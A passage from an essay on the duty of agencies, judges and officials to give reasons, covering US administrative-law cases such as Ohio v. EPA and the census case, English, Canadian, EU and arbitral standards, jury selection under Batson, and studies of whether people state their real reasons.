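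That duty comes from the law on changes of position, which the Court had set out in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had started to treat isolated swearwords on television as indecent after years of overlooking them. The Court held that an agency changing its policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself in more detail if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have come to rely on the old policy. Courts can check this because the agency's earlier reasons are on record, which fits Schauer's account of reasons as commitments.

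Agencies also owe answers to outsiders. Before issuing most regulations, an agency publishes a proposal and invites comments, and it must respond to the significant ones. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), a missing response was enough to suspend a national pollution rule. Ozone drifts across state borders, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed a single plan to cut the emissions that cause it in 23 states. Its model worked in stages:

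1. It estimated what each method of reducing emissions cost per ton.
2. It predicted how far emissions in each state would fall if factories and power plants adopted that method.
3. It estimated how much ozone would then fall in the states downwind.
4. It looked for the "knee in the curve", the level of spending beyond which extra money bought very little cleaner air, and required measures up to that level.

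EPA could impose the plan only on states whose own plans it had validly rejected. Courts put 12 of those rejections on hold, and those 12 states accounted for more than 70% of the emissions that EPA meant to address. Industry groups had commented that EPA would need a new assessment if it did not reject the states' plans as expected. Under EPA's final rule, the plan would continue in whichever states remained. EPA did not explain whether the point where more spending brings little further reduction in emissions would be the same for those states.

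Justice Gorsuch, writing for a majority of five, said that "awareness is not itself an explanation". The clause showed that EPA knew about the problem but did not address it. He allowed that there might be a reason why the number of states made no difference, but the rule did not give one. The case resembles *Comcast*, where an economist had modelled four sources of harm but only one remained in the case. In both, someone used a model built for one set of facts on another without showing that the change did not matter.

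Justice Barrett's dissent, for four justices, makes a serious case that it did not matter. She read the documents as showing that EPA had set its limits industry by industry from nationwide data, so a cement kiln in Ohio would face the same limit whether 23 states took part or one. EPA had said so in April 2024, but the majority would not consider an explanation that came after the rule. Barrett also doubted that anyone had raised the objection clearly enough to deserve an answer. The most relevant comment was one sentence in a complaint about the order of EPA's actions. The majority replied that the government's own lawyer could not say for certain that the analysis would give the same result for fewer states.

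If Barrett was right about the model, the Court suspended a rule that was sound but badly explained. Arbitrary-and-capricious review allows that outcome because a judge who cannot rerun the model can still see that the agency has not answered a relevant question about it. This kind of review also encourages opponents of a rule to file as many objections as they can and wait for the agency to miss one.

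Courts sometimes defer to an agency's assumptions. In *Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, made for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. Justice O'Connor reasoned that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

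### How much latitude does the agency get?

The Court decided *Baltimore Gas* two and a half weeks before *State Farm*, and lawyers have been citing them against each other ever since. Open Casebook traces the difficulty to *Overton Park*, in which the Court told judges to be "searching and careful" but also called their review "narrow". The Federalist Society's *Arbitrary and Capricious Review at the Court* describes the rulings since then as a zigzag.

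In *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Court moved towards deference. The FCC had relaxed three limits on how many broadcasters and newspapers one company could own, predicting that this would not harm ownership by women and minorities. The evidence was sparse, but the FCC had repeatedly asked for information and commenters had sent very little, according to The Regulatory Review's *Returning to Agency Deference in Communications Law* (2021). All nine justices upheld the decision. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that a court "simply ensures" that the agency stayed within a "zone of reasonableness". He had first used that phrase in his separate opinion in *Regents*, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh quietly rephrased the arbitrary-and-capricious standard in FCC v. Prometheus* points out.

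Two rulings in 2025 also favoured agencies. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC*, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had rejected companies' applications to sell new e-cigarettes. The Fifth Circuit accused the FDA of a "surprise switcheroo" because it had judged the applications by criteria that did not match its earlier guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The National Law Review explains that the appeal court had read vague guidance, full of caveats, as a firm position, so the FDA had less of a change to justify. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) notes that the Court assumed, without deciding, that the duty to explain a change covers non-binding guidance.

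*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* concerned the Surface Transportation Board's approval of a railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. The appeal court faulted the board's environmental study for omitting the effects of separate projects upstream and downstream of the line. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to none. Kavanaugh held that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" over what such a study covers and should not "micromanage" choices within a "broad zone of reasonableness", as quoted in Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the ruling clarified the existing standard, modified it or created a new one. The ruling may not carry over to other statutes, because it concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study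 environmental effects but does not dictate what they then decide.

These decisions are easier to reconcile than their language suggests. Gorsuch quoted the *Prometheus* standard in *Ohio* and ruled against the agency, and Kavanaugh joined him. The FCC had looked for evidence and explained how it interpreted the little it found, whereas EPA had left an objection unanswered. Courts are much more likely to uphold an agency accused of predicting badly than one that failed to address a question. This distinction does not settle every case, and in *Ohio* the justices split five to four over whether there had been a question for EPA to address.

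### Should courts look less hard?

Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that law professors greatly overstate the importance of *State Farm*. They counted 64 Supreme Court decisions on arbitrariness from the term of *State Farm* onwards and found that agencies had lost only five. On the count least favourable to their argument, agencies won about 88% of the time. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court's cases are not a representative sample and that agencies did somewhat worse in the D.C. Circuit, the appeal court that hears many such challenges. The figures also leave out weak decisions that agencies improved or dropped because they expected to defend them in court.

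Gersen and Vermeule argue mainly from what is rational when time and information are limited. An agency may have good reason to adopt a policy without comparing it with every alternative, or to choose an assumption it knows to be rough, because finding out more would take too much time or money. They would have courts set aside a decision only if the agency lacks even this kind of reason. They concede that nothing in *State Farm* rules this out. White let agencies act under uncertainty if they explained why they were not waiting for more evidence, and an agency that wrote "another study would take five years, and the delay would do more harm than a mistake" would be giving such a reason. The practical disagreement is over how readily a judge should accept such a reason.

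They also argue that experts know things they cannot easily explain to outsiders, so a judge who insists on a full explanation may reject a sound decision. This is probably true of some decisions. But a judge could not tell an agency with real skill it cannot express from one with a hunch, because both would send the court much the same document. White quoted an earlier warning that expertise could otherwise become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion".

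Bolinder reaches a similar conclusion from history. In a 1936 case about accounting rules for telephone companies, Justice Cardozo wrote that a court could intervene only if a rule was so at odds with accounting principles "as to be the expression of a whim". Bolinder argues that Congress adopted this lenient test in 1946 and that *State Farm*, properly read, is consistent with it. Yet Cardozo went through the companies' objections one at a time and checked the agency's answer to each. Deference of this kind therefore limits how good an agency's reasons must be, but the agency must still have reasons. Bolinder would also keep this lenient review strictly separate from the question of whether the agency had legal authority, which judges should decide without deferring to anyone.

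In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a case about lead in petrol, judges of the D.C. Circuit had disagreed over the more basic question of how judges without scientific training should review technical evidence. Judge Bazelon doubted that they could assess it reliably, and wanted them to make sure that the agency's procedures exposed its reasoning to experts who could. Judge Leventhal thought that judges had to learn enough of the science to check the reasoning themselves. Anyone auditing an AI system with more expertise than their own would face the same choice. *Ohio* partly combines the two approaches, because outsiders raised the technical objection and the judges checked whether EPA had answered it.

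### Why the court sends the decision back

A court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate usually remands the decision, meaning it sends the decision back for the agency to reconsider or explain better. In *State Farm*, White declined to order airbags, or even to hold that the evidence favoured them, because Congress had given that choice to the agency and the Court had found only that the agency had not justified its own. A good justification might still exist, but if judges supplied it themselves, they would be making policy on a subject they knew less about than the agency did, and the agency would never have to show that it had thought the matter through.

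On reconsideration, an agency may reach the same result, as the Securities and Exchange Commission did, or a different one. After *State Farm*, the Secretary of Transportation required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986, according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief.

While the agency reconsiders, its decision stays in effect unless the court also vacates it. Some lower courts remand without vacating, so that a pipeline or railway can keep its approval while the agency repairs the analysis. The Supreme Court has never ruled directly on this practice, though Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, thinks that *Seven County* could be read as implicitly endorsing it.

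Remand can also waste time. Section 706 requires courts to take account of "the rule of prejudicial error", also called the harmless-error rule, under which they should not overturn a decision because of a mistake that made no difference. This is hard to reconcile with *Chenery*, which seems to require remand whenever the agency's stated reasons fail. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that every federal appeal court will nonetheless uphold a flawed decision if it is confident that the agency would decide the same way again. The Supreme Court has been inconsistent. In 2009 it applied the ordinary harmless-error rule to an agency without mentioning *Chenery*, and in 2023 it insisted on remand in all but exceptional cases without mentioning the harmless-error rule, as the same journal complains.

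The conflict came up again in the e-cigarette case, because the FDA had not considered the companies' marketing plans. The Court acknowledged the conflict but did not settle it. According to The Regulatory Review, the Court indicated that a court may skip the remand if the error had no bearing on the procedure or substance of the decision, but that proof that the agency would have reached the same result is not always enough. To decide whether an error was harmless, a judge has to answer a counterfactual question about what the agency would have done without it. The judge has to answer from the file, because no court can make the same officials decide the case again as if for the first time.

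## What must a written opinion contain, and who may decide without one?

Judges who hold agencies to their stated reasons must also state reasons for many of their own decisions. Justia's *Rule 52. Findings and Conclusions by the Court; Judgment on Partial Findings* gives the main rule for US federal courts. A judge who decides a civil case without a jury must set out specific findings of fact and, separately, the legal conclusions drawn from them. The separation matters because an appeal court decides questions of law afresh but may overturn a finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong. The judge may state the findings aloud instead of writing them down.

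EDRM's *Rule 52* exempts judges from stating findings when they rule on a motion to dismiss or for summary judgment, where the question is whether a case should go to trial at all. The judge does not decide which side's evidence to believe on such a motion, and the appeal court will consider the ruling afresh, so it relies less on what the judge wrote.

### How little is enough?

Victor Rita lied to a grand jury about a kit for building a machine gun. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended 33 to 41 months in prison. Rita asked for less, citing his poor health, the risk that prisoners would take revenge on him for his past work in law enforcement, and his more than 25 years in the armed forces, where he received 35 awards. The judge asked about each point. The judge then said he could not find the recommended range "inappropriate" and that the public needed protection, and he imposed 33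 months.

In *Rita v. United States* (2007, reproduced by FindLaw), the US Supreme Court held that a sentencing judge had said enough to meet a statutory duty to state his reasons in open court. Justice Breyer wrote that a sentencing judge must satisfy the appeal court that he has considered the parties' arguments and has a reasoned basis for his decision. He can be brief when he follows the sentencing guidelines in a typical case, because the commission that wrote them has already done much of the reasoning. He must explain any departure from them, and should normally explain why he rejects a serious argument for a different sentence.

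Rita's judge had not explained that, so Breyer reconstructed the explanation from the transcript. He concluded that the judge had listened to each argument and must have thought Rita's circumstances were not unusual enough to matter. A court could not have done this for an agency under *Chenery*. Breyer may have been right about what the judge thought, but the transcript would have been the same if the judge had given no thought to the military record after the hearing. Justice Stevens called the failure to mention the military record in the explanation "a serious omission", but he joined the ruling out of respect for the trial judge's discretion.

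English law treats officials and judges differently. In *R v Home Secretary, ex parte Doody* (1993), prisoners serving life sentences for murder wanted to know how the Home Secretary had decided the minimum time they had to spend in prison. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, accepted that officials had no general duty to give reasons but held that fairness required reasons here, because without them a prisoner could not tell whether he had grounds to challenge the decision.

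In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal said that a trial judge's reasons must let the parties see why one of them won and the other lost. The judge need not answer every argument, but must identify the issues that decided the case and explain how he resolved them. If two experts disagreed, he must give some reason for preferring one, even if it is only that her evidence fitted better with the other facts. An appeal court that finds the reasons inadequate can invite the judge to supply more. This saves the cost of a new trial, but it lets the judge write reasons to answer a complaint he has already read, which is close to what the US Supreme Court refused to allow in the DACA case.

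The fullest English statement of the duty to give reasons comes from a planning dispute. Mrs Porter, a 62-year-old Romany woman, had lived since 1985 without planning permission in a mobile home on her own land in the Green Belt, where policy allowed such development only in "very special circumstances". An inspector granted permission to her personally, citing her serious ill health, her status as a Gypsy and the lack of another site. The Court of Appeal quashed his decision and called for "a much fuller analysis".

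The House of Lords' *South Bucks District Council and another (Respondents) v. Porter (FC) (Appellant)* (2004) restored Mrs Porter's planning permission. Lord Brown held that reasons must be intelligible and adequate. They must show what the decision-maker concluded on the "principal important controversial issues", without leaving substantial doubt about whether he misunderstood the law. They can be short and need not mention every relevant consideration. The inspector had not discussed how the illegality of Mrs Porter's long stay affected her case, but he had set out the planning history, and Lord Brown would not infer that he had overlooked the illegality. A challenger must also show that the gap in the reasons caused real prejudice, as it might if a refusal left a developer unable to judge whether a different scheme would succeed.

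Lord Brown acknowledged that others might have decided differently, but added that "there is no mystery as to what moved the inspector". He treated the letter as evidence of what had caused the decision, but it is reliable evidence only if the inspector wrote it candidly. He also quoted Lord Bridge's warning that courts should not test officials' "skill in draftsmanship rather than the substance of their reasoning". A reviewer of AI judgments would find it hard to avoid testing draftsmanship, since language models write well whether or not they have reasoned well.

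### Must the reasons be right?

Canadian courts look more closely at whether the reasons support the result. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to Russian spies living under false identities. Canada gives citizenship to almost everyone born there, but not to children of diplomats or other representatives or employees of foreign governments. An official cancelled Vavilov's citizenship on the ground that his parents had been such employees.

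In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that an official's reading of a statutory exception was unreasonable because the official had not dealt with strong indications, in the rest of the statute and in the treaties behind it, that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities. The Court held that where the law requires reasons, those reasons must themselves justify the decision through a coherent chain of analysis that fits the facts and the law. It is not enough that the decision could be justified. The reasons need not be perfect or answer every argument, but failing to address a central argument may suggest that the decision-maker did not properly consider it.

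Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons for them, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the reasons showed the institution's thinking clearly enough for the people affected to understand the decision and for the Court to review it. The Court treated the correctness of the reasons as a separate question, so a decision can satisfy the duty to give reasons and still be annulled because the reasons are wrong.

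In investment arbitration, where foreign companies bring claims against states, nobody may review whether the decision was right. At the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a committee can annul an award only for a few serious defects, including a failure to state reasons. The best-known discussion of that defect is the 1989 decision in *Maritime International Nominees Establishment (MINE) v. Government of Guinea*. MINE and Guinea had agreed to form a company to ship bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Guinea then gave the business to another firm, Afrobulk, and a tribunal awarded MINE about $12.2 million in lost profits and interest.

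The committee held that reasons suffice if a reader can follow the tribunal "from Point A. to Point B." and on to its conclusion, even if the tribunal made an error of fact or law. The committee declined to assess whether the reasoning was adequate, because doing so would draw it into deciding who should have won.

Even so, the committee annulled the damages. The tribunal had rejected MINE's two main calculations as too speculative. It then made its own by assuming that an arrangement like Afrobulk's, worth 50 cents a ton, would have lasted ten years, although Afrobulk had dissolved before its two-year deal ended. The committee held that the tribunal could not reject such hypotheses as speculative and then rely on them. The tribunal was also required to answer Guinea's argument that the contract limited any damages to one year's worth, and it did not, though it may have had a good answer.

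Lawyers in all these systems would agree that the losing party and a reviewer must be able to follow the decision, and that the reasons must deal with the main points in dispute but can be brief and leave out minor arguments. They disagree about how weak the reasoning can be and still be adequate. For Lord Brown, reasons were adequate mainly if a reader could tell what the inspector had decided and why. The Canadian court also asked whether the reasons supported the decision, but the ICSID committee refused to ask that unless the tribunal had contradicted itself or given frivolous reasons.

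None of these tests is designed to check whether reasons are faithful. Danish law comes closer because it requires an official's explanation to be truthful, but a caseworker could truthfully list the grounds that support a refusal and leave out the one that prompted it. The letter refusing the care allowance because the applicant cooks and shops alone would probably pass in all of these systems if it answered her main argument, even if her surname had prompted the refusal.

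### Who may decide without reasons?

A jury can convict someone of murder without giving reasons. Its members deliberate in secret and may agree on guilt without agreeing on which witness persuaded them, so there may be no shared explanation to publish. The European Court of Human Rights considered this practice in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had answered "yes" to four short questions about Richard Taxquet, convicting him of murdering a politician. The questions did not refer to the evidence against him, and he could appeal only on points of law.

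The Court held that jurors need not explain themselves, but that a defendant must be able to understand why they convicted him. A judge can make that possible by directing the jury on the law and the evidence, or by asking it precise questions. Taxquet's jury had not received enough of either, and the Court found his trial unfair. Where a jury gives no reasons, the law relies more on controlling what the jurors hear and what they are asked to decide.

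Appeal judges also sometimes uphold a ruling without an opinion. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, may do so if an opinion would have no value as a precedent. The losing party usually has the trial judge's reasons already, but an affirmance without an opinion does not show whether the appeal judges accepted them or reached the same result in another way. The US Supreme Court has therefore held that its own summary affirmances endorse only the outcome.

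Australian judges must generally give reasons, but officials have no general duty to do so at common law. In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), a public servant who had missed a promotion appealed to a board, which turned him down without explanation. The High Court held that the board did not have to give him reasons. Chief Justice Gibbs doubted that anything an official did after making a decision could affect how fairly it had been made, and thought that a general duty should come from parliament. Statutes now require reasons for many decisions. Gibbs's argument is weaker if officials decide more carefully when they expect to write reasons.

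### The US Supreme Court's emergency orders

The most disputed exception concerns the US Supreme Court. The Court decides about 50 to 80 cases a year after full argument, usually with a signed opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The “Interim Docket” or “Shadow Docket”* (2026), the Court also issues thousands of other orders, many of them without reasons. Most are routine, but some decide whether the government can carry out a policy while a lawsuit against it continues. Under Rule 52, a trial judge who blocks a policy with a preliminary injunction must state findings and conclusions, but the Supreme Court can suspend that injunction without stating any. Fritze, in *Justice Kavanaugh defends Supreme Court’s terse emergency docket orders*, reported that the Court used one paragraph of standard wording in July 2025 to let the Trump administration go ahead with mass layoffs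 at the Department of Education.

Such orders have become common. The second Trump administration made 30 emergency applications between January and early November 2025 and won 24, while the Biden administration made 19 in four years. ProPublica counted 63 emergency orders in the term that ended in October 2025, compared with 56 decisions on the regular docket. By August 2025, the Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the practice, had found seven rulings in the administration's favor that contained no analysis.

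The administration's lawyers choose which cases to bring, so its success does not prove favouritism. *Deep in the Shadows?*, an analysis of the Court's 2021–22 term, found that conservative interests did better than others on the emergency docket, but also in fully argued cases. It found little evidence that the Court was acting secretively. Still, when the Court gives no reasons, outsiders have less evidence for distinguishing consistent principles from political preference.

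Lower courts have a more practical difficulty, because they can follow the Supreme Court's reasoning only as far as the Court supplies it. In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that the president did not have to reinstate senior labour officials he had fired. Its short opinion did not address a 1935 precedent protecting the heads of independent agencies. Lower courts followed that precedent when the president fired members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and in July the Supreme Court reversed them. Later that year another trial judge, Tanya Chutkan, declined to extend a thinly explained order to the case before her. "This court cannot make that leap," she wrote, according to The Washington Times (2025). Justice Gorsuch has nevertheless insisted that the reasoning in emergency decisions binds lower courts.

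Supreme Court justices disagree about how much the Court should explain its decisions. Justice Kagan told a judicial conference in July 2025 that "courts are supposed to explain things." Justice Kavanaugh replied days later that the Court was writing more than it used to, and that writing too much risked a "lock-in effect", in which a snap judgment is published before the justices have properly considered the case. Justice Barrett has made the same argument.

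Justice Alito defended the Court in a 2021 speech, which he reprinted with a postscript in his 2026 book *So Ordered*. He attributed the missing explanations to outside deadlines and maintained that the orders set no precedent. Vladeck (2026), a law professor whom Alito names as the docket's most prolific academic critic, summarises and disputes this defence in *256. So Unexplained*. He answers that most of the cases had no such deadline, and that in February 2021 the Court treated an order without a majority opinion as a precedent. The Shadow Docket Sunlight Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would require the Court to publish its reasons and each justice's vote in many of these cases.

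Kavanaugh's worry about lock-in follows from the idea that reasons commit the person who gives them. A justice who has put a hasty view in writing may find it awkward to abandon that view. But an unexplained order also has lasting effects, because employees who lose their jobs may have found others by the time the Court hears the full case, and an emergency ruling is sometimes the last one that makes a practical difference. Lock-in is a better argument for giving short reasons, labeled as provisional, than for giving none.

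### When can silence be better?

Mathilde Cohen, who observed the French deportation hearings, makes a more general case for deciding without giving reasons in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015). She values reason-giving but argues that it can conflict with efficiency, clear guidance and sincerity.

Efficiency is the most familiar of these, since a judge who writes ten pages on a routine motion has less time for the next case. Guidance can suffer because every extra reason gives later lawyers something to argue about, and a court that is unsure of its reasons may do less damage by announcing only the result. Sincerity is a particular problem for courts with several judges. Three judges may agree that an applicant should lose, but for different reasons. If they must issue a single opinion, it may contain reasons that none of them fully accepts.

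Efficiency is a weak argument for letting a language model decide without a written opinion, since it can write ten pages in under a minute, although somebody still has to read them. Sincerity matters more, because demanding a single clear reason for a decision that had none encourages the decision-maker, human or AI, to make one up. A reviewer might learn more from an honest note that the case was close.

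### Do higher stakes require fuller reasons?

The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Vavilov* that when a decision has severe consequences for someone, the reasons must reflect the stakes. An official who takes away a person's citizenship or livelihood must explain why the decision is right despite what it will do to that person. The House of Lords rejected such a sliding scale for planning decisions. Lord Brown suspected that the Court of Appeal had demanded more from the inspector in Mrs Porter's case because protecting the Green Belt was important. He held that the necessary detail depends on the issues in dispute, which were simple in her case.

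The stakes often help determine whether a decision-maker must give reasons at all. *Doody* concerned years of a prisoner's life, while the committee in ICSID's bauxite case held that the tribunal did not have to explain an award of $275,000 in legal costs. Juries are an exception, since they decide some of the gravest cases without giving reasons. When reasons are required, how much the decision-maker must write usually depends on how much the parties disputed and, as in *Rita*, on whether the decision departs from what the rules would normally produce.

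Suppose a council stopped an allowance that a disabled woman had relied on for ten years, and the only dispute was whether she could now cook for herself. Under Lord Brown's approach, a short letter explaining how the council had settled that question would be enough. A Canadian court would also expect the council to show that it had considered how she would manage without the money.

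## Do people state the reasons that moved them, and does the duty improve decisions?

A judge who reviews a decision usually assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. In the United States this assumption is close to a rule of law, though a few exceptions let courts question it. Researchers have tested it by changing one fact in a case and checking whether people whose decisions change as a result mention that fact in their reasons.

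### When may a court question an official about a decision?

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture cut the fees that agencies selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. The agencies sued, and a court held the disputed part of their fees, which grew to more than half a million dollars. The Supreme Court struck down the Secretary's order in 1938 because his procedure was defective. He reopened the matter and in 1939 set fees for the disputed years at the same level as in his first order. The trial court then let the agencies' lawyers question him in person about how much of the record he had studied and what he had discussed with his subordinates. They emphasized a memo favourable to the agencies that he had disregarded.

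In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that the Secretary of Agriculture "should never have been subjected to this examination" about how he reached his decision. Nobody may cross-examine a judge about that, and Frankfurter thought that an official who decides cases deserves the same protection. The Secretary's answers had shown only that he handled an enormous record much as judges do.

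In a 1907 case about a claim to land, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court had already refused to "make an inquisition" into another Secretary's mental processes. It also assumed that he might have had good grounds he left out of his letter, even if the ones he gave were bad. The Court later dropped that assumption in *Chenery*, which held agencies to the grounds they gave. Since then, American officials have had to defend their stated reasons but have seldom had to prove that those were their real reasons.

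Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, assuming that officials did their duty properly unless someone shows otherwise. In *Overton Park* the Supreme Court allowed an exception for a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", after which a judge may order officials to testify or hand over documents from outside the record. Challengers therefore need strong evidence of misconduct before they can use the court's powers to look for more.

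The presumption depends on officials generally deserving it. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and colleagues, 2026) documents conduct by the executive branch since January 2025 that has led courts to stop giving it the benefit of the doubt.

### A reason that passed one test and failed another

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were US citizens. He said that the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Census Bureau had predicted that the question would discourage some noncitizens from replying, and had recommended using other agencies' records instead.

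In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), five Supreme Court justices held that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's decision to add a citizenship question to the census was reasonable and reasonably explained. He had weighed the value of fuller data against an uncertain risk of fewer replies. But Chief Justice Roberts, one of the five, joined the other four in sending the decision back because the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

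Most of the evidence for this came from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents, which the government had left out of the record and later agreed to add. Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, and nothing in the documents suggested that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Ross himself eventually contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's formal request drew heavily on contributions from Ross's staff, and the department declined the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other ways of supplying the data.

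Ross's memo therefore gave adequate but unfaithful reasons, and no one could have discovered this by reading it more carefully. But Roberts kept the ruling narrow. Under it, officials may arrive with a policy already in mind, ask lawyers to find support for it, and have unstated political motives. A court may not reject a stated reason merely because there were others. Roberts objected that enforcing the Voting Rights Act did not explain the decision at all, and added that courts should rarely see a record this extensive.

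Justice Thomas, writing for three justices, objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. Because opponents can accuse the government of pretext over almost any important policy, he foresaw an "endless morass" of demands for documents. Justice Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, said judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were his "real reasons". Thomas had a point about the burden, since this inquiry took a trial and thousands of pages to examine one decision. The ruling is also fairly easy to evade, because an official who wants to hide a motive can put an acceptable reason in the first email.

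The government could have tried again with a better explanation, but it had told the justices it needed to finalise the census form by the end of that month, as SCOTUSblog reported. It abandoned the question in July 2019.

### Comparing one juror with another

In jury selection, courts test sincerity routinely. Each side in a US criminal trial may remove a set number of potential jurors without explanation, using what lawyers call peremptory strikes. *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors to choose whom to strike by race, and judges enforce it in three steps:

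1. The defendant points to signs that a strike was racially motivated.
2. The prosecutor gives a race-neutral reason for it.
3. The defence answers, and the judge decides whether the reason is genuine or a pretext.

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court had an unusual amount of evidence for the third step. The same prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers, who is black, six times for the murder of four people. The prosecution had the chance to remove 42 black candidates across those trials and removed all but one of them. In the last trial, it removed five out of six. The prosecutor asked those five people a total of 145 questions and asked the eleven white people who served on the jury a total of 12.

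The Court then looked closely at one of the five, Carolyn Wright. The prosecutor said he struck her partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father. Wright had some connection with 34 people involved in the case, but among the white candidates, Pamela Chesteen knew 31, Bobby Lester 27 and Harold Waller 18. Chesteen and Lester had also dealt with Flowers's relatives at the bank where they worked. The prosecutor did not individually question any of the three about these connections, and he accepted both Chesteen and Lester. He also made two false claims, that Wright had worked with one of Flowers's sisters and that another black candidate was Flowers's aunt.

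Seven justices used a rough counterfactual test and concluded that race had been a substantial part of the motive for striking Wright. A judge cannot repeat the jury selection with a white Carolyn Wright, so the judge looks for similar white candidates and checks whether the prosecutor's reason would have removed them too. The match is never exact: the furniture store had once sued Wright over a debt, which she had since paid, and Thomas argued in dissent that any competent lawyer would have struck her.

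A prosecutor can also undermine the comparison through his questioning. If he questions black candidates at length and asks white candidates almost nothing, he will probably find something to object to in the black candidates, and the transcript will contain little about the white candidates to compare it with. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the Court, therefore treated the unequal questioning as evidence in its own right.

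Alito voted with the majority but wrote that in a less unusual case he would have had "no trouble" upholding the strikes, because many lawyers would have shared the prosecutor's stated concerns. If he was right, the pretext was provable because one prosecutor had made dozens of similar decisions, most of them recorded in transcripts.

The test is also useless if the judge skips it. *Case Summary* (Denning, 2026) describes *Pitchford v. Cain*, another Mississippi death-penalty case with the same prosecutor and trial judge as *Flowers*. The prosecutor struck four of five black prospective jurors, one for returning to court 15 minutes late. The judge declared each reason race-neutral and moved on without hearing the defence's reply or deciding whether any reason was genuine. Mississippi's highest court held that the defendant had given up the argument by not making it at trial. In 2026 the US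 Supreme Court ruled five to four that this conclusion was unreasonable.

### Reasons in the laboratory

Ross's staff were looking for a rationale and presumably knew it. It is more troubling for the law if people who are trying to be honest also give the wrong reasons. Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that they often do. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

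Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe what causes their own judgments and, when asked, give a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. Critics, including Smith and Miller (1978), replied that each person in such experiments sees only one version of the situation and cannot be expected to notice a pattern that appears only across a whole group. This is a fair defence of the shoppers' honesty, but it does not make their stated reasons much more reliable. A caseworker also sees one applicant at a time, so her sincere account of one refusal may leave out a tendency present in hundreds of refusals.

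Sommers and Norton (2007) applied the same approach to *Batson* in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*. They asked about 200 college students, law students and practising lawyers to imagine prosecuting a black defendant and choosing which of two prospective jurors to remove with their last peremptory strike. One was a journalist who had written about police misconduct, and the other was an executive who was sceptical of statistics. The researchers varied which of them was black. Participants struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was black and 53% when he was white. Very few mentioned race in explaining their choice. They tended to cite whichever drawback the black juror had. Both drawbacks were real concerns for a prosecutor, so a judge hearing any one of these explanations would have had little reason to doubt it.

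Judges are trained to put aside their sympathy for a defendant. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn 2016) reports an experiment in which 32 US federal judges spent 55 minutes on a real, lightly edited appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and also varied a weak precedent, an earlier decision that offered some guidance without settling the case. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the conviction differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and points of law and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's character.

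This result calls for caution. Thirty-two judges is a small sample, and Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, points out that they wrote their reasons only after reaching a verdict they could not go back and change, so their opinions were after-the-fact explanations. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, did not find the same bias in a later experiment. They published their plan of analysis beforehand and gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the outcome, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

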